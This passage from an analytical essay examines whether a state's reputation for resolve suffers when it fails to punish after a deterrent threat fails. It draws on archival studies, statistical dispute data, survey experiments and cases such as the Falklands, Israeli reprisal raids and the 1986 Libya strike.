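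A more serious limitation is that Khrushchev was mostly practising compellence. He wanted the West to leave Berlin, and he let his deadlines lapse when it stayed. A deterrent threat fails more conspicuously, because the other side does what it was told not to do. The Rhineland is a closer parallel. France and Britain were bound by treaty to oppose German troops there, but neither used force when the troops arrived, and German generals still feared both countries two years later.

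Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in War on the Rocks that sceptics' methods hide the influence of reputation, because past actions may already have shaped what leaders believe about an opponent's interests.

### Mercer's argument from psychology

Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion some years earlier, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), but for a different reason. Press thinks that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to an opponent's record, while Mercer argues that even leaders who do pay attention will often explain the record in ways that give the opponent no reputation.

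A reputation forms only if an observer attributes someone's behaviour to their character and expects that character to show in other circumstances. If a colleague arrives late during a rail strike, you blame the strike and don't conclude that she is unpunctual. Psychologists call these explanations attributions and have found that they are biased. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* describes Mercer's argument that we tend to attribute other people's unwelcome behaviour to their bad character, and their welcome behaviour to circumstances or our own efforts.

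Applied to disputes between states, this gives four predictions.

| What the observer sees | How the observer feels about it | Likely explanation | Reputation that may form |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | Unwelcome | Character | Resolute |
| An adversary backs down | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
| An ally stands firm | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
| An ally backs down | Unwelcome | Character | Irresolute |

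When an adversary retreats, a government is pleased and will probably credit its own firmness or superior forces. Since these may be missing next time, it has no reason to assume that the adversary will retreat again. Adversaries therefore rarely get a reputation for weak resolve. When an ally fights for it, a government may decide that the ally was only protecting a valuable market, and so will not count on the ally to fight when no market is at stake. If the ally doesn't fight, the government will call it weak. Allies therefore rarely get a reputation for resolve, however many threats they carry out.

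The table supports only part of the sceptics' case. An adversary that stands firm can acquire a reputation for resolve, so a state that carries out a failed threat might frighten its enemies a little more than one that lets the matter drop. Since d is the difference between those two outcomes, Mercer's psychology alone doesn't make it zero. His psychology does imply that deterrence theorists overestimated both the harm that letting the matter drop does among adversaries and the good that punishing does among allies. His verdict that a reputation is not worth fighting for also depends on the history.

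That history consists mainly of three crises before the First World War, as the chapter list of Mercer's book shows. In 1905 Germany challenged French plans for Morocco, but it was largely isolated at an international conference the following year and gave way. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina. Russia objected on behalf of Serbia but accepted the annexation in 1909 under German pressure. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir, Britain backed France, and Germany settled for territory in central Africa. In each crisis a major power backed down, and the same powers soon faced each other again.

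Mercer found that backing down in these crises did not lead adversaries to discount a state's later threats. Russia's retreat in 1909 illustrates why. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and then gone through a revolution, so its opponents had an obvious reason other than its character for its weakness. An opponent who had inferred that Russia would always abandon Serbia would have been badly wrong in 1914, when Russia backed Serbia.

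Mercer later extended the argument to the Korean War. In a passage that Appel (2013) quotes in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, Mercer reports that leaders in all these crises worried about their reputations, but that their worries were often mistaken. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. The French were anxious, but according to another passage, reproduced in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*, they did not doubt that the United States would act. They feared that American resolve would bring on a major war over a place of little strategic value. This fits Mercer's theory even though the United States was France's ally, because in that theory observers explain an action according to whether they wanted it, and the French did not welcome American firmness.

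Critics have attacked this reliance on the observer's wishes. The political scientist Dale Copeland pointed out that in a long alliance, a government may think of its ally as part of its own side and the common enemy as the outsider. The bias would then favour the ally, which could earn a reputation for resolve. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* challenges the theory's account of adversaries, using militant Islamists' views of American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s. Militants welcomed a superpower's retreat and still thought it revealed weakness. Osama bin Laden taunted the United States in 1996 over its withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia. But the article also finds that the militants' biases prevented firmness from producing a reputation for resolve. A government deciding whether to punish such people is therefore worse off than Mercer's theory implies, because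 retreating may damage its reputation even though standing firm would not improve it.

### Third World wars and regional interests

American strategists during the Cold War worried most about retreats in distant places. According to the publisher's account of Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions*, the United States joined many conflicts in the Third World more to deter the Soviet Union than to protect any particular interest there. Hopf asked what the Soviets had learned from these conflicts between 1965 and 1990. Soviet archives were largely closed, so he worked mainly from the public statements and writings of Soviet leaders and experts.

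The United States fought in Vietnam for years to show that it kept its commitments, and it lost. Deterrence theory predicts that such a defeat will invite further challenges, and the later growth of Soviet influence in Angola, Ethiopia and Nicaragua is consistent with that. But Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in such places to predict how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia.

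Hopf also studied Soviet losses, including the overthrow of a friendly government in Ghana in 1966 and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, and his results were mixed. The contents page of his book describes the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 as a "boon for deterrence", but also as proof that the theory needed expanding, and calls the use of force in Grenada sufficient but unnecessary. Public statements are weaker evidence than the private papers Press used, because Soviet officials had reasons to flatter or frighten their audience. But a regime eager to advertise American decline had a strong incentive to announce that the United States would abandon Europe next, and Hopf did not find it drawing that conclusion.

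Case studies leave some doubt about whether the author chose convenient cases. Danilovic (2001), in *The Sources of Threat Credibility in Extended Deterrence*, studied the question statistically, using major powers' attempts at deterrence between 1895 and 1985. In these crises, one power tried to protect another country that a rival was already threatening. Some theorists had advised governments to make such threats believable by sending costly signals and deliberately raising the risk of war. Danilovic compared this advice with the simpler idea that a threat is believable when the defender has a real stake in the region.

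Danilovic found that regional interests strongly affected whether such confrontations arose and how they ended. Interests also predicted the success of deterrence better than reputation did. Schelling had hoped that American commitments to distant places could gain some of the credibility of the commitment to defend California, but Danilovic's results imply that a rival will usually notice the difference.

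### Why leaders fear for their own reputations

The archives that persuaded Press also show, puzzlingly, that the American and British officials who ignored Khrushchev's record worried constantly about their own. They apparently believed that Soviet leaders were keeping track of Western retreats, although they themselves did not keep track of Soviet ones.

In September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, but it put them there anyway. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he remarked that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. Having said that it would not accept the missiles, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. Yet three days later he was treating Khrushchev's threat to Berlin as entirely real, despite four years of missed deadlines.

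Politicians often invoke credibility to win public support for a war, but they express the same fears in private, so persuading the public can't be their only motive. Shiping Tang, another sceptic, called leaders' concern for their reputation an irrational "cult", but that label doesn't quite explain it. A leader may remember his own retreats more vividly than anyone else does. If he is unsure how his opponents think, he may also prefer to fight over something small as a precaution, in case they would judge him by a retreat.

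Leaders differ in how much they worry about their reputation. Casler cites work by Keren Yarhi-Milo showing that leaders who habitually monitor how others see them are more willing to fight for reputation. Casler's own explanation is that officials learn to think about credibility in the departments where they make their careers. Diplomats spend their working lives trying to influence how foreigners see their country, so they associate credibility with reliability and resolve. Military officers have to carry out whatever the government threatens, so they think about whether they have the forces to do it.

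Casler's example is Greece, where the American government considered sending troops in 1947 and 1948 to prevent a communist victory. Loy Henderson, a senior State Department official, called the country a test tube that the whole world was watching. The Joint Chiefs judged sending even a token force "militarily unsound". Another diplomat, John Hickerson, complained that the military kept missing the point that the troops would be there to show determination, not to fight a war with Russia effectively. George Marshall, a career soldier who was then secretary of state, sided with the military. President Truman sent aid and advisers instead of combat troops.

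Casler's *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) tested the idea on more than 250 American national security officials. Casler asked them for advice on imaginary crises and also analysed older surveys of officials. Diplomats based their advice on the stakes for the country's reputation, while military officials based theirs on the available capabilities.

This may explain part of Press's puzzle. A president who wants to know whether the enemy can carry out its threat will ask people who assess its forces. One who wants to know how a retreat will look abroad will ask diplomats. The same government could then use current calculus theory for its opponents and past actions theory for itself without anyone noticing the inconsistency. This explanation goes beyond what the experiment tested, because Casler's officials were considering their own country's credibility,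 not an opponent's. Their answers also don't show whether the diplomats are right about foreign audiences.

### Holding back after a failed threat

If the sceptics are right, carrying out a failed threat does little to improve future safety. For the government on the violent border, the $8 million air strike is worth its cost only if hearing of it lowers a raider's chance of attacking by at least 7.4 percentage points. An attack on an empty depot will hardly influence a raider who considers only the government's aircraft and how much it cares about the border. The government would do better to spend the money on border guards, which would change the raider's calculation directly.

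Holding back is also less dangerous than its critics suppose. After reports that Syria's government had used chemical weapons, which President Obama had called a red line, advocates of American intervention feared that inaction would encourage North Korea and Iran. In *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013), Press and Jennifer Lind replied that Kim Jong Un would look at an alliance more than six decades old and growing American attention to East Asia when deciding whether the United States would defend South Korea. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, they add that Iran's leaders would similarly consider how much the United States wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

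This reassurance applies only where the threatener's interests and power are plain. If Washington had little at stake in a distant dispute, its threats there would be weak whether or not it had bombed Syria. Press also limits the claim to crises, writing on Dartmouth's website that a country's credibility, "at least during crises", comes from its power and interests. Most of the evidence concerns great powers whose forces and alliances everybody could see, so it is less informative about a new government or a small armed group whose interests outsiders can only guess at.

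The theory also creates a problem for threats in Schelling's narrow sense, those that the threatener would prefer not to carry out. Reputation was supposed to give the government a reason to carry them out anyway. But if opponents consider only what the government would gain by punishing on the next occasion, they will disbelieve its next threat of this kind too, and the first punishment will have been wasted. The government can still make such threats believable, but it has to do so before the attack by changing the situation, for example by stationing troops where an attacker would have to kill them.

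During the Syrian debate, Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, mischievously suggested that if a government loses nothing by failing to enforce a red line, perhaps it should draw more of them, since even a bluff might work. But if opponents judge only power and interests, an empty threat will rarely impress them. It might help when they are unsure how much the government cares and take the threat as evidence. Once governments began bluffing freely, though, threats would reveal little about how much they cared, and opponents would go back to judging them by their military strength.

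## What do later studies find about the cost of backing down?

In 2015 the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that the sceptics had looked for reputation in the wrong place. *Revisiting Reputation* compares how often other countries challenged states that had recently backed down and states that had not, and finds that those that had backed down faced more than twice the risk of a challenge. Much of the evidence since then comes from survey experiments, and most of it also suggests that backing down harms a state's reputation.

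### Interests, and the time before a crisis

Press treats reputation and interests as rival explanations of credibility. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that a reputation is largely a belief about interests. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, a government that sees a rival back down learns something about what the rival wants, and may conclude that the rival cares little about the issue or would lose a great deal by fighting. Its leader can later tell his advisers that the rival doesn't care enough to fight, without mentioning the earlier retreat. A historian reading the minutes would then count the remark as evidence for interests and against reputation. Press accepted that using an opponent's record to estimate its interests would count as reputation, but looked mainly for leaders who cited the record directly.

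*What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who stood firm in 2003 partly because he doubted that the United States would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. He had formed this opinion over two decades, as the Americans left Lebanon after losing marines there in 1983, stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, pulled out of Somalia and avoided risking their soldiers' lives over Kosovo. Someone who read only his discussions from early 2003 might find a low estimate of American resolve without the earlier events that had shaped it.

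This is a fair objection, but if any remark about interests may rest on an unspoken memory, no archive could rule out reputation. It also doesn't explain everything Press found. If American officials had been quietly using Khrushchev's missed Berlin deadlines to estimate his interests, they should have concluded that he cared less about the city than he claimed, but they became more worried.

The second objection is that an opponent's past conduct should have most effect before a crisis, when leaders are deciding whether to start one. They already know about that conduct then, whereas during a crisis they also have fresh evidence, such as troop movements and what the other side's diplomats tell them. Political scientists call discouraging challenges before any crisis has begun "general deterrence", and a study confined to crises would miss it.

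Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 illustrates this. Argentina had claimed the islands for decades, and Britain would not force the islanders to accept a transfer. Argentina's military government was confident that Britain would not fight for them. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred deals to force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956. His most recent example was Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where in his view Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. After the invasion began, the Argentines stopped discussing such precedents. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out, a historian who looked only at the weeks before the British task force arrived would find no direct evidence that the precedents had mattered.

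Britain fought and recovered the islands, so the Argentines had misjudged it, but a misleading reputation can still lead to war. A more serious difficulty is that the junta also wanted to distract Argentines from troubles at home, and a government keen to invade will tend to find encouraging precedents. Suez is an odd precedent to choose, since Britain sent troops there before American pressure made it withdraw. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge the domestic motive but think the junta would probably not have invaded if it had expected Britain to fight.

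### Nearly two centuries of disputes

To find out whether the Falklands were typical, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a standard list of 2,332 militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, which includes threats of force and border violations as well as wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded separately whether each had challenged the other. Otherwise, a dispute started by a government that had just backed down could have looked like a challenge invited by its weakness. Leaders who have just backed down may pick a fight to restore their reputation. President Ford, for example, responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, soon after the defeat in Vietnam.

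Many disputes end in ways that observers could read either as weakness or as resolve. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but gained politically, partly because it had shown that it would fight a stronger army. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used only the two outcomes they thought were unambiguous. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and as having fought and won if it used force and achieved all its aims. Stalemates, compromises and other mixed results counted as neither.

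They also assumed that memories fade. A country that backed down scores 1 the following year, 0.9 the year after, and so on until the score reaches 0 after a decade. The exact rate is a guess, but they also tried others.

| Comparison | Risk of being challenged |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year, against not having done so for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the target had recently been in | More than twice as high |
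| The same, leaving out the opponent to which the target had yielded | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| Fought and won last year, against not having done so for ten years | About a third lower |

The 60% figure matters most for Schelling's argument because it comes from countries that had not been party to the original retreat. They still drew a lesson from it, though a weaker one than the opponent who had profited. Yielding in a dispute about something other than land had a far smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not reliably distinguish that effect from chance. They found much the same pattern for disputes about who should govern a country, but not for disputes about policy, perhaps because that category is so mixed. These results give only limited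 support to Schelling's fear that a concession in Asia would invite trouble in Europe.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could find no difference between the effects of retreats by leaders who were still in office and retreats by leaders who had since left. Apparently, a country can't repair its reputation by replacing the leader who backed down.

The evidence that winning deters is weaker than the evidence that yielding invites challenges. Victory had no visible effect until Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the number of disputes each country had been in. This adjustment is understandable, since countries that win wars tend to be the ones that get into disputes, but it makes the result depend more on the statistical method.

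### What a doubled risk amounts to

A doubled risk may still be very small. The list contains about 12.5 disputes a year. The number of countries grew greatly over the period, so this estimate uses a round figure of 100. Each country could challenge 99 others, which makes 9,900 possible pairs of challenger and target. If each dispute involves one pair, the chance that a particular country will challenge another particular country in a given year is about one in 800, and doubling it makes it one in 400.

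With 99 potential challengers, the average country can expect 0.125 challenges a year, or one every eight years. A 60% increase raises this to 0.2 a year. If the extra risk then fades over ten years, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assume, it adds up to about 0.4 of a challenge over the decade, or four extra disputes for every ten retreats. Some of these disputes might involve only a threat or a border violation, but backing down also predicted challenges when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted only disputes in which people died.

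These averages combine pairs of countries with very different risks of conflict. Most pairs of distant countries will never fight, whatever either of them does, while hostile neighbours may clash every few years. The rule of thumb for punishing a challenger uses d, the drop in a later party's chance of challenging, in percentage points. If a study finds that the risk doubles, we can't calculate d unless we also know the starting risk.

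Suppose that, for the government on the violent border, letting a raid pass would double the chance of an attack on each later occasion, while an air strike would keep that chance at its usual level. If the usual level is 20%, the strike prevents a rise to 40%, so d is 20 percentage points and the strike is worth its cost. If the usual level is 5%, d is only 5 points and the strike is not worth its cost.

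### Retreat as cause or symptom

Countries that back down may be countries that others would challenge anyway, since a state with many quarrels has more opportunities both to yield and to face new challenges. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the number of disputes each target had been in during the previous ten years, the estimated effect of backing down fell from more than 2.5 times to a little over twice. The effect also remained when they excluded targets with no disputes in that period. This second test is important for anyone whose threat has failed, because they need to know how states that yield fare compared with other states that have been challenged.

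Weakness is harder to control for. A weak country backs down because it can't fight, and others may challenge it for the same reason, regardless of how it behaved last time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measure relative strength as the stronger country's share of a pair's combined power, which shows how unequal the two countries are but not whether the target is the stronger or the weaker. Backing down still predicted challenges when they compared each pair only with itself at other times, a test that removes permanent differences between pairs. But that test doesn't rule out weakness that changes over time. After Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, an opponent that challenged it again the following year might have been thinking only about the state of the Russian army.

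The fifteenfold increase for territory needs particular caution, because some of it probably reflects the danger of having a border dispute rather than the danger of giving way in one. A country that yielded over land last year has, or recently had, a disputed border, while most of the countries in the comparison do not. Its opponent may also have returned to claim the rest of the land.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments don't back down at random. If leaders stand firm whenever they think a retreat would ruin their reputation, the retreats that do occur will mostly be those that do it little harm. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth note in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018) that this kind of selection generally makes the harm from backing down look smaller than it is. So it would be rash to treat the doubling as either an upper or a lower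 limit.

In War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who studies American threats, points out that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record who won and lost disputes, not what anyone believed. In her view, the results show only that states that are good at winning disputes have fewer of them later.

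Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had already granted that a victory might create a reputation for strength instead of resolve, and they expected either reputation to discourage challengers. The difference matters to a government considering a reprisal, because challengers who are impressed by the winner's army will learn little from the bombing of an empty depot.

Pfundstein Chamberlain's own evidence concerns compellence. She found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always carried out the compellent threats it made in crises, yet most of those made since the end of the Cold War have failed. Saddam expected an American attack in 2003 and still resisted. She explains this by distinguishing a state's willingness to start military action from its willingness to bear heavy losses afterwards and to inflict great violence. The United States can bomb a weak country at little risk to itself, so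 its readiness to do so is little evidence of how it would behave in a long war. A low-risk punishment after a failed deterrent threat may be uninformative for the same reason.

Her findings don't really contradict the statistics, because she asked whether targets gave in to American demands, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked whether anyone started a dispute. The two sides also agree about more than their exchange suggests. Schelling thought that the effect on Soviet expectations made the Korean War worth 30,000 American dead. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo consider that far too many today, when in their view the United States has no adversary comparable to the Soviet Union. They argue that reputation matters because a state with commitments in several regions can't station enough troops in all of them, so it gains a good deal if some challenges never come.

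### Experiments on how people judge resolve

An experimenter can decide at random whether a country stood firm or backed down, which removes most of the doubt about cause and effect. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) compared several theories of credibility using a conjoint experiment, in which volunteers judge imaginary cases whose features vary independently. It found that ordinary citizens are "intuitive deterrence theorists", who give considerable weight to a country's capabilities, its stake in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. These cover every part of the old deterrence formula, including past actions, which Press leaves out. In a second study, elite decision-makers agreed with the public about costly signals, and both groups thought democracies less resolved than autocracies. The abstract reports no such agreement about past actions,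 where sceptics would most expect leaders to differ from the public.

Renshon and his co-authors wanted to know whether a reputation belongs to a country or to its leader. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 people in the United States about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They varied four facts at random: whether A had stood firm or backed down in its earlier disputes with B, whether it still had the same leader, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. On average, people put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm.

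Much of this reputation outlasted the leader. When A's leader had complete control over foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised people's estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office, and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. Leaders with very little control also acquired a smaller personal reputation. People evidently tried to work out who had made the earlier decisions and whether that person would make the next one.

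Country A is an easy test of whether reputation matters, because participants know almost nothing else about it. Renshon and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in February 2015 with a detailed story, adapted from a war game, in which Iran had left talks on its nuclear programme and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Americans already had strong opinions about Iran, but they still put the chance that it would stand firm at 32% if it had backed down before and 66% if it had not.

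These effects are much larger than any in the dispute data, partly because the experiments measure how far people change their opinion of a country, not how much more likely anyone becomes to challenge it. A government may come to think its neighbour is a coward and still leave it alone because it wants nothing from it. Even a hostile government will change its plans only if its new estimate crosses the threshold, in Kreps and Wilson's terms, at which a challenge becomes worthwhile or stops being so.

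Most of these volunteers were members of the public, while Press's theory is about leaders with a great deal to lose. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) eases this concern somewhat by citing Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 48 experiments run on both elites and the public. For 88% of the 162 effects he examined, there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Still, no survey can reproduce the volume of intelligence reports and diplomatic messages that reaches a president in a real crisis, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves expect reputation to matter least in those conditions.

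### Beliefs about beliefs

A reputation can grow because each side thinks about what the other believes. Suppose A stands firm and B decides that A is resolute. If A realises this, it will expect B to give way next time and will be more willing to stand firm again. B can foresee that, which gives it another reason to give way. From a survey experiment on people chosen to resemble decision-makers, Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul estimated that such reasoning accounted for 40% to 70% of the effect of past behaviour (*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, 2021).

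If that is roughly right, a punishment has its full effect only when each side knows that the other knows about it. A neighbour whose spies discover a secret reprisal may think the government tougher than before. But the government doesn't know about the discovery, so it won't expect the neighbour to give way, and much of the benefit disappears.

The result also makes leaders' anxiety about their standing look less foolish. A president who believes his rivals think him weak will expect them to press harder, so he may give way sooner. His fear could then hurt his country even if his rivals had never paid attention to his record.

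### New leaders and domestic fights

The political scientist Danielle Lupton thinks that reputations belong largely to individuals and form early. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, discuss her book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), which combines survey experiments with a study of what Khrushchev thought of Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. Lupton found that a leader's first statements and actions count most, because observers have little else to go on. Resolute statements raise expectations, and a leader who then acts irresolutely damages their reputation. Once formed, a reputation is difficult to change.

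Lupton also found that a new leader's conduct matters a great deal, whatever the predecessor did. This is hard to reconcile with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that a change of leader makes no difference. The experiments on Country A and Iran suggest a position between the two, since both the country's record and the leader's influenced participants. According to Lupton's account, a president who threatens retaliation in his first months and then doesn't respond to an attack has more to lose than one who does the same in his eighth year.

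Two reviewers in the roundtable doubt that anyone can separate a leader's record from the circumstances. Brian Blankenship says that words and deeds are hard to interpret without knowing the situation the leader faced, and Kathleen Powers adds that enemies may look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Alexandre Debs, who introduces the discussion, says sceptics could still reply that circumstances matter most in explaining conflicts between states, though he thinks they now have to contend with Lupton's findings.

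Leaders may even earn an international reputation through what they do at home. When President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, his national security adviser called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,878 people. In their scenario, the United States and an imaginary country, Arcadia, were disputing a stretch of sea. Each person read about five possible Arcadian leaders with different histories and judged whether each would send the navy if the United States imposed a blockade.

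| What the leader had done | Rise in the share of answers expecting him to use force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 percentage points |
| Used force against protesters | 24 percentage points |
| Taken power in a violent coup | 11 percentage points |
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 percentage points |

A second experiment confirmed the general pattern but did not show that any single domestic act was as informative as an earlier crisis. It is surprising that shooting protesters comes so close to being as informative. Goldfien and colleagues explain that a timid leader has a reason to fight in a minor international crisis, because fighting makes him look tough in later ones. Observers know this and discount what they see. A leader whose hold on power is in danger has more pressing concerns than his image abroad, so his behaviour is better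 evidence of what he is like.

This is a problem for the argument that a government should punish for the sake of its reputation. The more obviously it punishes for that reason, the less its opponents learn about how it would act when it had something else to lose. Kreps and Wilson's model suggests a partial answer. In its early rounds, challengers learn nothing when the government punishes but would learn a great deal if it didn't. A reprisal that doesn't improve a government's reputation may therefore still be worthwhile because it prevents damage to that reputation.

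By 2020 the academic debate no longer favoured the sceptics. Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed several new books in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) and saw an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. But they criticised scholars for paying too little attention to the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and for focusing on reputation for resolve at the expense of other kinds. They did not think anyone could yet fully explain how leaders draw conclusions from the past.

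### After the withdrawal from Afghanistan

The Taliban took Afghanistan with unexpected speed in August 2021, as the United States was completing its withdrawal. Politicians and commentators predicted that allies would lose confidence and rivals would take advantage. The Gallup World Poll was already interviewing people in many countries that month. In *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, Myrick and Marble (2026) compared answers from the 30 days before Kabul fell with answers from the 30 days after. Their sample contained 17,258 people in 24 countries. After adjusting for country, earlier trends and personal characteristics, they found that approval of American leadership had fallen by 4.7 percentage points. By comparison, it had risen by about 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. Approval of Russia and China did not rise after Kabul fell.

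So the withdrawal did harm the United States, but perhaps not in the way Schelling feared. Gallup asked people whether they approved of the job American leaders were doing. Someone appalled by the scenes at Kabul airport could disapprove and still be certain that the United States would defend Japan. Myrick and Marble suggest that people were reacting to how the Americans left, since polls showed that many foreigners supported the decision to leave.

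Kim, Byun and Ko ran a series of survey experiments on credibility itself, which Myrick and Marble cite as the most direct evidence that the withdrawal from Afghanistan may have reassured some allies. Americans who were reminded of the withdrawal tended to think that it would damage their country's credibility in East Asia. Reminding South Koreans and Chinese of it had no such effect. When told that leaving Afghanistan might free American forces for East Asia, people there became more confident that the United States would keep its commitments. This fits Press's theory well, because the East Asians were thinking about where American power would be next. The Americans, like Kennedy's advisers, overestimated how harshly foreigners would judge a retreat.

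These surveys are compatible with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results. Afghanistan was a long war in a poor country that had no formal alliance with the United States, so South Koreans had good reason to think their own case was different. The dispute data also suggest that observers draw weaker lessons from past behavior when the situations are less alike. But the surveys are evidence against the claim that any conspicuous retreat harms credibility everywhere.

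### Yielding compared with withholding punishment

Nearly all this research compares governments that stood firm with governments that gave way while there was still something to win or lose. After a deterrent threat has failed, there may be nothing left to win or lose. When the British task force sailed in 1982, Argentina held the Falklands, but Britain could still take them back, and it showed how much it wanted them by fighting for them. If the Argentines had instead wrecked the harbour and gone home, Britain would have recovered nothing by bombing an Argentine port. Other governments would have learned that Britain was willing to accept losses for revenge or for its reputation, but not how hard it would fight for territory it could still save.

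This difference matters if, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in their first objection to the sceptics, past actions matter because they reveal interests. A government that declines to bomb an empty depot may then reveal very little, and it might still fight fiercely for the border post. But if a government can't guard its border and relies entirely on the fear of reprisals, raiders who see it hold back have nothing else to fear.

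The categories in the dispute data also don't match the choice between punishing the raid and letting it drop. Suppose that the border guards resisted the raid. If the government then let the matter drop, it did not clearly yield, because it gave in to no demand. If it bombed the depot, it used force, but it could hardly be said to have achieved all its aims with two guards dead and the customs post burned down. Either case might fall among the mixed results that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out of both categories. Their finding that yielding doubles the risk of a challenge therefore can't be used to estimate how much withholding a punishment raises that risk.

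The closest evidence is still Tingley and Walter's laboratory game. An ordinary defender gained nothing in the current round by fighting, yet backing down still invited challenges. But the players knew nothing about each other except their records, and they could easily see whether a defender had fought.

Real observers may not even agree on that. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026), a study of how people judge Chinese resolve, describes reactions to military exercises in which China's forces crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. Many foreign observers took the exercises as proof that China was ready to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it was unwilling to follow up its threats with real military action.

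## Has punishing after a failed threat restored deterrence in practice?

Governments that punish an attacker often announce afterwards that they have restored deterrence. To check this, we would need to know how many attacks would have followed if the government had held back, which nobody can observe. Quiet after a reprisal may mean that it worked, or that the enemy had nothing more planned. If attacks continue, there might have been even more without the reprisal. Dafoe and colleagues warn that studying only crises makes the problem worse, because a reputation that deters every challenger leaves no crisis to study.

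We can still see how punished governments reacted, and Israel's borders in the 1950s provide an unusually long series of punishments.

### Israel's reprisal raids

After the armistice of 1949, thousands of Palestinians crossed into Israel from Jordan and from the Gaza Strip, which Egypt controlled. Most came to recover belongings, harvest their old fields or steal, but some killed Israelis. Israel could not guard the whole frontier, so it warned the neighbouring governments that it would hold them responsible. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, argued in 1955 that Israel could not protect every water pipe and every family asleep in bed, but could make the consequences of killing Israelis too severe for Arab governments to accept.

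In October 1953 infiltrators threw a grenade into a house in the Israeli town of Yehud, killing a mother and two of her children. Israeli soldiers then attacked the Jordanian-held village of Qibya, blew up dozens of houses and killed more than 60 people, most of them women and children. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion publicly blamed angry Israeli settlers. Few people abroad believed him. If they had, the raid could have done little for the government's reputation, because they would not have known the government ordered it.

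Jordan had already been trying to stop infiltrators, and after Qibya it tried harder, moving more troops to the border. But the killing continued, and in March 1954 gunmen killed 11 people on a bus at Scorpion Pass in the Negev desert, though it was never certain where the gunmen had come from.

Egypt reacted very differently. In February 1955, days after infiltrators had killed an Israeli cyclist, Israeli paratroopers attacked an Egyptian army camp in Gaza and killed nearly 40 soldiers. By the end of the year Egypt was sending organised squads of raiders, the fedayeen, into Israel, and had arranged to buy a large quantity of Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said the Gaza raid had driven him to it. This may be partly an excuse, since he had other reasons to want weapons, including his rivalry with Iraq. Israel invaded the Sinai in October 1956,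 and the Egyptian border then stayed mostly quiet for a decade. But by then Egypt had lost a battle for the whole peninsula and United Nations troops were stationed on the border, so the reprisals can't explain much of the quiet.

The raids put pressure on both governments, but Jordan's rulers didn't want infiltration and could respond by policing it, while Nasser had to satisfy a humiliated army. The Gaza raid may well have made later challenges more likely, which would make d negative in the rule of thumb.

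### Libya and Lockerbie

President Reagan promised future terrorists "swift and effective retribution" in January 1981, as he welcomed home the American hostages from Iran. After gunmen attacked the Rome and Vienna airports in December 1985, he blamed Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, imposed sanctions and warned of further steps. On 5 April 1986 a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American troops. Ten days later American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi, hitting targets that included Qaddafi's compound. Lindberg notes in Sokolski that the strike fell well short of a serious attempt to remove him.

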